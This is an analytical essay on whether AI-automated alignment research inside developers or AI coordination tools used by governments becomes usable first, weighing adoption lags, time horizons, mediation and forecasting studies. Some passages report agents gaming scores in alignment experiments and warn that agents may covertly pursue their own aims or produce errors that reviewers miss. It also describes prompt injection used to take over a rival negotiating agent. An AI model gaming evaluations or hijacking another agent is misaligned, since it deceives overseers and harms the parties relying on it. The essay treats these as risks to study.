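# AI Developers' Internal Use of New Models and the Slower Adoption of AI by Governments: Which Safety Strategy Becomes Available First

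## Two strategies, two kinds of user, and what counts as available

AI might reduce the dangers of advanced AI in at least two ways. AI systems could do much of the research into making their successors reliably do what people intend, or they could help governments and companies agree to slow AI development and check that everyone keeps the agreement. The same models could serve both purposes, but the users would differ. The research would happen mostly inside the companies that build the models, while the agreements would fall largely to governments and international bodies, which receive new models later and take longer to start using them. Which strategy becomes available first may therefore depend on how quickly institutions adopt the models, as well as on what the models can do.

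A company's staff can use a new model before it is released to outside users. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large set of new results from an internal model. It had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but it gave no date for releasing the model. Mathematicians anywhere could read the manuscripts. OpenAI's staff could use the model the next morning for code or safety experiments, subject to the company's rules, while a foreign ministry that wanted to try it on a draft treaty had to wait.

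The wait may be long. Seven weeks later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies doubted whether their newest models were safe to release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of her report, still listed the OpenAI mathematics model as unreleased. It also mentioned that one option under discussion was to offer the strongest systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications, a list that does not include treaty work. Outsiders cannot check what these sources say about the models, and Anthropic told Axios, Mills's outlet, that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

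These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company, often before outsiders can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, for two reasons. A company gains most by automating the work of its own AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most expensive labour, and holding a model back denies it to competitors. They admit that they have limited evidence that this already happens, because companies publish little about internal use. The clearest case they found is GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it.

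### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of that work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how a developer might do this. The developer first builds AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirms that they are not covertly pursuing aims of their own. It then uses each generation of agents to gather evidence about whether the next is safe. People hand over more of the research as the agents improve, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks.

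An everyday task in such a programme is quite modest. Chatbots tend to agree with a user who states something false, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Someone who wants to reduce it reads the earlier work, picks a training method, trains a small model with it, and checks whether the fault has shrunk without damage to the model's other abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this job to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before any results came in. An AI monitor checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome on several tests. The score for each test is the share of the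 possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model gets 40% on a test with a ceiling of 100%, and the trained model gets 70%, the method has closed half the gap between the untrained model's score and the ceiling. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across tests. This mean is zero if the score on any one test does not improve, so a method could not score well by improving on only a single test. For all ten faults in the study, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents never saw.

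Outsiders can do this kind of research on public models, but developers can also do it on models they haven't released. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used an agent to train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved before the model was finished), and the trained checkpoint scored close to the released model on the same ten faults. A company does not normally share its checkpoints, so its own researchers are the natural first users of this strategy.

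### Coordination tools in the service of restraint

Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A company with a lead can use it to do safety work without anyone else's permission. But the lead may be short, and if the company drops out of the race altogether, the others carry on. Collective restraint addresses this, but it requires an agreement or a regulator.

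Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with a race between two countries. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to go slowly, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so it may well prefer to go slowly too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one the countries end up in depends largely on what each believes about the other. Carlsmith does not claim that these are the real numbers, and he notes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would rush whatever its rival did.

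Coordination tools are AI tools that help parties understand a situation, negotiate, reach an agreement or verify it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes automated negotiation and treaty verification among them. Companies might use these tools with one another, but the hardest agreements are international, and the users for those are mainly ministries, regulators and treaty bodies.

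Treaty work also involves routine tasks. For example, forty governments might send a treaty office their comments on a draft clause that would require companies to report any very large training run. By morning, the staff would need a table showing which governments object to which words, and two or three alternative wordings that most of the forty could accept.

The two strategies can complement each other. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, thinks that automated alignment research helps a lot, but that it still matters how much time the AI systems have to do it. Restraint could give them more time.

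### What a time horizon measures

Discussions of what AI can do often rely on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve on which the model's predicted chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%.

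A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for that long, since models usually finish much faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

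The figures are also rough. METR (2026) cited a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The choice of tasks matters more than this imprecision when comparing the two strategies. METR draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. The sycophancy experiment is similar work, but sorting out the objections of forty governments is not. Time horizons also vary between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A long time horizon is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can run alignment experiments, but much weaker evidence that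 it can help draft a treaty.

### From capability to reliance

Even good evidence of capability leaves open whether anybody uses the model. Five stages lead from one to the other:

1. Capability: the model can do the task.
2. Access: the institution has permission and the technical means to run the model.
3. Authorisation: the institution formally approves the system for use with its own data and networks.
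4. Integration: the institution connects the system to its records and fits it into the daily work of its staff.
5. Reliance: real decisions depend on the system's output.

Capability is what a model can do. Adoption begins when an institution gets access to the model and ends when the institution relies on it. The adoption lag is the time from when a model can do a task to when an institution relies on it for that task.

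If the treaty office's ministry buys every member of staff a chatbot licence, the office has access, and a survey might well record it as a user of AI. A desk officer can ask the chatbot about published treaties, but she cannot paste in the forty governments' confidential comments until somebody approves the system for such material. Even after approval, the chatbot has no connection to the archive that shows what each government accepted in the last round. Once somebody has built that connection, the head of delegation may still ask her lawyers to redo the table by hand before she takes it into the negotiations, in which case the office does not yet rely on the chatbot.

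Her caution would be reasonable. METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If the chatbot gets each government's position right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all forty entries are correct is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. A delegation that misstates a government's position in a negotiation may suffer for it. In the sycophancy experiment, by contrast, most of the agents' attempts could fail without harm, because Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best.

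A developer also passes through the middle stages quickly, since it owns the model, sets its own rules and employs the people who build the connections. Reliance is harder, even for a developer. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated alignment research ends in a judgement about whether the next model is safe to deploy, and that no test settles this directly. Researchers have to decide how much a set of indirect measurements proves, and how far separate pieces of evidence share the same flaw. People are unreliable judges of such questions, so agents that learn from human approval may produce work whose remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues think a developer could therefore deploy a dangerous model in good faith, even if the agents were not sabotaging anything.

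There are already small signs of the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 agent runs, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. They caught and excluded those runs, but their tests had clear answers. A developer can therefore make real use of agents to run hundreds of alignment experiments and still have no good grounds for basing a deployment decision on their conclusions.

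### First to appear, first in use, in time to matter

People who ask which strategy comes first may be asking which capability appears first, which is a question about models. They may instead be asking which strategy somebody uses first, which also depends on how long adoption takes. For example, a model might be good enough to compare negotiating positions two years before another can run alignment experiments. The experiments could still start earlier if the developer needs a week to adopt its model and the treaty office needs three years. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) likewise separates the technical requirements of a change from the time that deployment and adoption take.

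Each strategy has its own deadline, so the one that comes into use first could still be too late, and both could be. Alignment research has to deliver before the developer builds or deploys the next, more capable generation, so it faces a new deadline with every model. Coordination tools have to be in working use while the parties can still choose to slow down. The margins may be narrow. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought argues that during rapid progress even a small speed-up could change whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to address.

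There are three competing views on what decides which strategy becomes available first. One view is that the adoption lag decides it, because developers can use a new model almost at once and governments cannot, so automated alignment research becomes available first whichever capability appears first. Others hold that coordination tools can be in use first, because useful versions need less capable models and people can start building and adopting them now. A third view is that authority and political will decide it, because only those with the power to slow AI development can use restraint, and they have to want to.

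## The case that adoption delay decides which strategy comes first

The view that the adoption lag decides the matter draws on several authors, and no single paper seems to set out the whole argument. The nearest formal treatment, by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, concerns how long a pause in AI development can hold, not how institutions take up AI tools. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

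1. Developers are the first users of their own models.
2. They do not have to buy a model before they use it for their own research.
3. Governments do have to buy models, and then approve them and connect them to their own systems.
4. The resulting delay is long compared with the pace of AI progress.
5. Automated alignment research can therefore be in use first, even if models became good enough for coordination work earlier.

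The claims about developers come from Stix and colleagues, who expect companies to use their best models first. They add that a company could in principle use a model at any stage of its safety development, even before adding the safeguards that outside customers get. They describe this as speculation, since outsiders cannot see what companies do.

The main source on government adoption is Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay about the US federal government. Vaintrob lists procurement rules, old IT systems and legal requirements among the causes of slow adoption, and expects many of them to persist. Companies get early access to the best models and face competitors who will overtake them if they don't adapt. Cotra, a researcher now at METR, raises a similar worry in an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (80,000 Hours, 2026),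 that regulators may have "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have "fast cars".

Medicine gives some idea of how long such delays can be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems that match human accuracy at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. Regulators have to approve them, hospitals integrate them and doctors learn to use them. Government ministries go through similar steps.

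The argument depends mainly on how long the adoption delay is relative to the pace of AI progress. When progress is fast, models may acquire quite different abilities within months of each other, and a two-year delay would more than cancel the head start of whichever ability appears first. When progress is slow, that head start could last for years, and the same delay might not matter.

Adoption delay can change which strategy comes first only if AI can help with coordination before it can do alignment research, and there is some reason to think it might. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that near-term AI could make complex negotiations much more tractable because it can process large amounts of data quickly. Cotra leans the other way. She told 80,000 Hours that much AI safety research closely resembles ordinary machine learning research, at which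 models are already strong, while AI may not be very good at negotiation or policy design by default. If she is right, alignment research is also ahead in capability, and slow adoption by governments only lengthens its lead.

### Capability date plus adoption lag

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates AI methods, the applications that people build on them, and the adoption of those applications, and argues that the three proceed on different timescales. *What will be left for us to work on?* illustrates this with software engineering. Programmers used coding agents, products that turn a model's abilities into something practical, rather than using language models directly. Alignment researchers can often use the same coding agents, while a treaty office may need a product that nobody has built yet.

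A simple model puts everything that happens after the capability appears into the lag:

usable date = capability date + adoption lag

If models become capable of coordination work before alignment research, alignment research is still usable first when the government's adoption lag exceeds the developer's by more than that head start. Suppose, for illustration, that models become capable of coordination work at month 0 and of alignment research at month 12, and that the developer takes 1 month to adopt a new model and the government takes 24. Alignment research is then usable at month 13 and coordination tools at month 24. The order reverses if the government's lag falls below 13 months.

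The table varies the example. Coordination capability appears at month 0 in every row, and all the figures, which are in months, are illustrative.

| Case | Alignment capability appears | Developer's lag | Alignment research usable | Government's lag | Coordination tools usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 12 | 1 | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| Faster government | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Slower developer | 12 | 14 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
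| Slower AI progress | 36 | 1 | 37 | 24 | 24 |

Alignment research comes first only in the starting example. The last row shows why the pace of progress matters. Suppose alignment research requires a model to handle tasks eight times as long as coordination work does. Eight is three doublings, so if time horizons double every 4 months, models can do coordination work 12 months before they can do alignment research. If time horizons double once a year, the gap is 36 months, and a government with a 24-month lag can still use AI for coordination before models can do alignment research.

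New rules could slow developers down. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* describes laws that would require safety evaluations before a company uses a model internally. In the starting example, such a law would reverse the order only if it pushed the developer's total lag above 12 months.

A developer can also lengthen the government's delay by keeping a model to itself. If it waits 6 months before releasing a model that can do coordination work, and the government then takes its usual 24 months to adopt it, the government can't use coordination tools until month 30. Cotra thinks that a company with a large lead might hold back its best models or price them too high for most outsiders. She expects access to be fairly open when AI first begins to automate AI research, because the leading companies will probably be close together, but she is much less sure about what happens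 later.

### One developer can start alone, but an agreement needs several parties

The example so far has one developer and one government, but several companies build frontier models. Any of them can begin automated alignment research without the others, so the shortest of their lags sets the starting date. An agreement has to wait for every party it needs, so its date depends on the longest lag. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why an agreement needs more than one party. Most of the risks can be mitigated satisfactorily only if several or all of the relevant actors adopt the mitigation.

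Suppose three states will sign an agreement only once each of them can rely on the same verification tool, which takes them 9, 18 and 30 months. The fastest state is ready at month 9, before the developer starts alignment research at month 13, but it has to wait until month 30 for the slowest. If the slowest state halves its lag to 15 months, the agreement still has to wait until month 18, because the state that takes 18 months is now the slowest.

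The number of parties also affects the odds. If each of the three states independently has a 50% chance of being ready by month 13, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If three developers each have the same independent 50% chance, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Forethought argues that one group can usually speed up a helpful AI application on its own, while delaying a harmful one may require consensus. A small team could therefore build a good negotiation tool without anyone's permission, but it can't by itself get rival governments to trust the results.

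Many coordination tools don't need that much trust, though. For example, a treaty office can use a chatbot to sort comments from forty governments without any of those governments using AI. The longest delay matters mainly for tools whose output every side has to accept, such as a system that looks for hidden training runs.

Alignment research can run into the same problem at a later stage. One developer's findings make another developer's models safer only if the other developer applies them. Suppose the new methods are available in month 12, and three developers take 1, 4 and 20 months to put them into practice. Alignment research is first in use in month 13, but the last developer's models go without it until month 32, which is later than the three-state agreement. The shortest lag therefore determines when alignment research is first used, but it is a much weaker guide to when that research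 protects everyone.

### How far behind a late adopter falls

Vaintrob also claims that the same delay can cost a government more and more over time. If AI capabilities improve faster than linearly, an institution that stays a fixed number of months behind will see the capability gap grow. When time horizons double at a steady rate, the newest model's horizon is longer than the late adopter's by a factor of

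2^(lag / doubling time)

With a 4-month doubling time, the factor is 2³ = 8 after a lag of 12 months and 2⁶ = 64 after 24 months. For example, if the newest model can handle tasks that take people 16 hours, a government 12 months behind has a model that can handle 2-hour tasks, and a government 24 months behind has one that can handle 15-minute tasks.

The gap in hours grows, but the ratio stays the same. A year later in the same example, the newest model can handle 128-hour tasks and the model from 12 months before can handle 16-hour tasks. The difference has grown from 14 hours to 112, but the factor is still eight. Cotra makes the same distinction about companies and countries. If everyone grows at the same constant percentage rate, the ratio between leaders and laggards stays fixed. The ratio grows if growth speeds up, because the leader reaches each faster stage first. If the doubling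 time fell to 3 months and stayed there, a 24-month lag would eventually mean a factor of 2⁸ = 256.

However, a government may not need the newest model. In the starting example, models were already good enough at month 0 for coordination work, such as comparing drafts of a treaty. If the government adopts one of those models by month 24, it will have an adequate tool even if the newest models are much better.

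An old model may be inadequate for tasks that get harder as AI improves. Inspectors might have to catch a company that uses much newer models to hide a training run, or officials might have to judge claims about systems far beyond any they have used. Vaintrob worries that problems like these may arrive so fast, and be so technical, that normal levels of government competence are not enough.

The factors of 8 and 64 also depend on the assumption that progress on software tasks carries over to coordination work. Cotra expects models to do worse the further a job is from machine learning research and software engineering. Part of the reason is that developers find out almost immediately whether a model's code ran and can train the model on that result, but it may take a year to find out whether a plan worked. A reviewer can approve a white paper today, but training on that approval teaches a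 model to write papers that seem plausible, whether or not the plans in them would work.

Negotiating skill may therefore improve at a different rate from skill at software. If it doubled only once a year, a 24-month lag would put governments behind by a factor of 4 rather than 64. Even that factor would measure only the length of tasks a model can handle. A delegation whose model can handle tasks eight times as long will not get agreement eight times as fast, because the other governments still have to consult their ministers.

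### Why an agreement may not be able to wait

Delay does the most harm when there is a deadline, and in Gan's model one can arise even during a pause. Two countries, one of them six months ahead, agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities. Either could secretly resume, so the agreement holds only while the other would have enough time to respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's calibration. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later.

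As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than at least one of them gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

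AI verification tools are one possible way to cut that cost. If a tool halved the cost and both countries had it working by month 18.9, they could keep cooperating for almost 13 months longer. If they began adopting it on the first day of the pause and took 24 months, it would arrive about five months too late. But Gan finds that if both countries commit to verified safety research during the pause, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 25.5, so the tool would arrive just in time.

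These dates should not be taken as forecasts, because Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes what each country stands to gain. But the general problem does not depend on the exact figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side. It estimates that one verification mechanism would take one to two years to develop, and warns that there may not be that much time if work begins only once the risks are acute. Extra money cannot always speed up the work, because some steps must be done in order.

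### Uncertain lags and unproven research

The weakest part of the argument is its estimates of the lags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread among software developers. This figure, like the one for medicine, describes adoption across a whole profession, but a treaty might need only a few well-equipped delegations. Experts also disagree about whether the gaps between capability and deployment will close quickly or persist.

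Small changes in the estimates can change which strategy comes first. Suppose the other numbers in the starting example stay the same, but we know only that the government's lag is between 6 and 30 months, with every value equally likely. Alignment research then has a 17/24 chance, or about 71%, of coming first. That makes it a reasonable bet, but coordination tools still have a substantial chance of coming first.

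Some government bodies may not lag behind developers. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, counts the UK's AI Security Institute with Anthropic and OpenAI among the few organisations that have access to models above a certain level of danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that home governments also be able to see risks that emerge while companies develop AI, perhaps through continuous evaluations of the models these companies use internally. Officials who test a model learn what it can do, which should help their colleagues prepare, but testing does not give a foreign ministry permission to use the model with confidential documents.

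Lags can also change suddenly. Vaintrob thinks the gap between government and industry might not widen if adopting AI became a top national priority, if AI progress levelled off, or if the government took more direct control of AI development. A crisis could also lead agencies to adopt AI in a hurry, which Vaintrob considers dangerous because they might cut back on testing and security. Forethought likewise thinks uptake can be fast once a technology is good enough, even if there are real delays before then. A lag of 24 months in normal times might shrink to a few months in an emergency, although a tool adopted that quickly may not deserve much trust.

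The other weak assumption is that access to a model soon yields usable research. The starting example compares two different kinds of lag. The developer's one month is the time it takes to get agents running experiments, while the government's 24 months are the time until real decisions depend on the tool. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers can easily judge whether the agents' evidence shows that a new model is safe. If a developer needed 14 months before it could reasonably base a deployment decision on that evidence, alignment research would be usable in this stronger sense only at month 26, two months after the coordination tools.

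According to Cotra, the developer would face a choice in the meantime. Having staff check everything the AI systems produce would slow the research, but if they stop checking, they may give power to systems they have no good reason to trust. She thinks control techniques, which aim to get useful work out of AI systems even if they are untrustworthy, could help with early systems.

The models might also be poor at safety research. Cotra considers a case in which AI systems are excellent at making their successors learn more efficiently but poor at everything else. The developer would then have immediate access to a very capable model, and AI progress would speed up without helping alignment.

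Cotra thinks it is more likely that companies will not use enough of their AI labour for safety. When 80,000 Hours recorded the interview in October 2025, the leading developers had said that AI would help make later AI safe, but had not committed to a particular share of their AI labour. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors would be close behind. She would like companies to raise the share steadily as models improve, since a large company will find it hard to redirect most of its work all at once.

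## The case that coordination tools can be in use first

*The first type of transformative AI?*, a Forethought essay by Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, asks which of the large changes that AI might bring will come first. It says that AI could reshape how people make sense of the world and make decisions before anything like superintelligent AI agents exists. This essay comes closest to opposing the argument from delay, which Vaintrob's essay on slow government adoption supports. The two essays are compatible because governments can be slow to adopt AI while people outside them, or a few people inside them, start using coordination tools early.

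### Three possible trajectories

The three authors sketch three trajectories. In a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough makes AI progress extremely rapid, and superintelligent systems arrive in a world much like today's. In a turbocharged economy, AI speeds up growth and research across many sectors, people learn by trial and error to handle AI agents roughly as capable as humans, and the intelligence explosion starts later. In the third trajectory, which they call "epistemics first", people build AI into the ways they find information, make decisions and coordinate, so institutions would have better tools by the time the most capable systems arrive.

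If the explosion will be silent, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important, though the paper suggests that preparing for a coordinated slowdown may also be worth trying. If epistemics comes first, large-scale coordination may become feasible, and people should lay the groundwork for it now.

The authors doubt that a silent explosion deserves most of the attention. They expect AI to have substantial effects before the most advanced systems exist, because today's systems already seem close to ones that could transform how people work and decide, and technologies rarely advance in large jumps. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but past technologies did not do research on their own successors, so the historical pattern may be a poor guide.

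To judge which will come first, they suggest asking what capabilities each change requires, how much attention and money it attracts, and how long deployment and adoption take. They also ask whether one technology makes it likely that another already exists, and whether people are deliberately pushing one ahead. The technical comparison somewhat favours coordination, because a model could probably summarise forty governments' comments on a draft clause before it could design and run alignment experiments. Investment favours alignment research, since companies spend heavily on models that are good at coding and machine learning, and alignment researchers can use those models too.

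Forethought calls its answers tentative, and is more confident that the order matters than about what it will be. It also thinks people can change the order by investing in some technologies over others or by speeding up their adoption.

### Mediation with the models of 2024

The best-known evidence that coordination tools can work with fairly weak models is a 2024 study of the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind researchers built this system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to find common ground within a group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, though some of them built it and so are not neutral judges.

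Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that go back to the group. The members rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to write a revised set. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

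*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The margin was modest, but the AI wrote each statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the findings held in a representative sample of the UK population. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than a proportional share.

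When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that the simulated election did most to make the statements popular. Much of the benefit therefore came from the procedure built around the language model that wrote the drafts. They add that people could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. For this kind of task, better procedures may substitute for better models.

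The choice of voting rule also matters, because negotiators have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose two members of a group of three rate draft A at 6 and draft B at 5, while the third rates A at 2 and B at 3. Draft A wins on total ratings by 14 to 13. If the third member exaggerates by rating A at 0 and B at 10, draft B wins by 20 to 12. If the vote counts only which draft each member prefers, A wins two to one in both cases. This is one reason to combine rankings instead of ratings.

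A later paper, *Habermolt* (2026), points out that an AI mediator can handle hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Habermolt therefore gives each participant an AI representative that deliberates for them. This saves time but adds the risk that the representative gets the participant's views wrong.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a consensus-seeking system may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. This objection is serious for a citizens' assembly, where people may need to work out what they think. It seems weaker for a treaty clause, because the governments are already looking for wording they can all sign.

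### Agents that bargain with each other

Mediation assumes a neutral party, but each side in a negotiation may instead have its own AI agent. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for such agents. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The others were a lease and a job offer, which involve several issues, so both sides can gain by trading concessions.

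Agents instructed to be warm and sympathetic reached deals more often. In the lease and job scenarios they also earned more points overall, but only because fewer of their negotiations broke down. When they did reach a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. For two countries that both fear a race, failure to agree may be the worst outcome, so a delegation might well accept that trade-off.

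All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, while those in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8. This fits the claim that coordination needs less capable models. But the comparison is biased in coordination's favor, because selling a chair is much easier than negotiating a treaty and neither study tested for the weakest model that could do its task.

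Vaccaro and colleagues also found in the competition that prompt injection, writing a message so that the other side's model treats it as an instruction, could be an effective strategy. A company might tolerate that risk in a contract for office chairs, but a foreign ministry could not let an agent negotiate on its behalf if the other side might take control of it this way.

### AI forecasts and the speed of uptake

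In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought suggests that AI forecasting systems with strong track records could help parties agree more closely on what to expect. In Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to race, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a forecast that both trusted could be valuable.

From January to April 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus held a tournament in which 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the best bots into one team and the professionals into another.

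On a scale where zero means the two teams are equally accurate, the bot team scored −1.25 in 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 interval includes zero, so the result shows neither that the professionals are still better nor that the teams are equal. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth. Over the summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The cup does not test entrants against the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months.

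Experts still disagree about how good AI forecasters are. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the benchmark compares AI models with old human results. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point about the date is fair. Dominus (2026) also points out in *The Copier Line* that on some questions the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, and that none of the 527 forecasters it had tested clearly beat that price.

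Whoever is right, forecasts have become much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, got a forecast from the startup FutureSearch in five minutes for $8. At that price, a legislator's assistant can now afford a forecast on a passing question.

This is why uptake can be fast once a tool is good enough. The treaty office's table shows the same effect. If errors are independent, raising the chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 99.5% per entry raises the chance that all forty entries are correct from about 13% to about 82%. A small improvement in the model can therefore mean that staff only need to check the table instead of redoing it.

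Hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, according to a co-founder of Preseen, another forecasting startup, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The same article reports that Preseen's competitor Mantic has worked for the British government. That shows a government can buy forecasts early, but not that its decisions depend on them.

### Forecasts that restraint would need

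Negotiators considering restraint would want to know what will happen if they sign an agreement. Such conditional forecasts are harder than predicting how many cars Tesla will sell. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters.

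Even a good conditional forecast may not show whether a treaty would reduce accidents. Suppose countries are most likely to sign a treaty just after a serious AI accident. Accidents might then be more common in the years after a treaty, even if the treaty makes each one less likely. To isolate the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases with the same background, such as recent accidents, how far ahead the leading company is and the state of relations between the countries. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could. The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

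AI progress is also unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts think this is a run of correlated bad luck, while others suspect that forecasting from past rates works badly for AI. If the second group is right, a forecasting tool could make governments more complacent about how much time they have.

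### Preparing before the models are ready

Much of the work of adoption does not depend on which model an institution uses. Forethought recommends collecting specialised data, building tests of how well a tool works, designing good interfaces and making sure institutions are willing to use the tool. It also suggests persuading those who control computing power to set some aside for useful applications. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes designs for several coordination tools.

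A treaty office could do much of this itself. It could digitise its archive of what each government accepted in earlier rounds. It could also have its lawyers write the correct table of positions for each of fifty old clauses, then use these to test every new model. If the lawyers had already agreed what score a model must reach, a passing result would immediately count in favour of using the model.

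In the arrival-time model, early preparation can change which strategy becomes available first. In the model's starting example, alignment research is usable at month 13 and coordination tools at month 24. If the government had done 12 months of its adoption work before the models were ready, coordination tools would be usable at month 12. Forethought thinks advance work could speed up some neglected applications by many months or even years, although the gain may be only weeks for the most commercially attractive applications.

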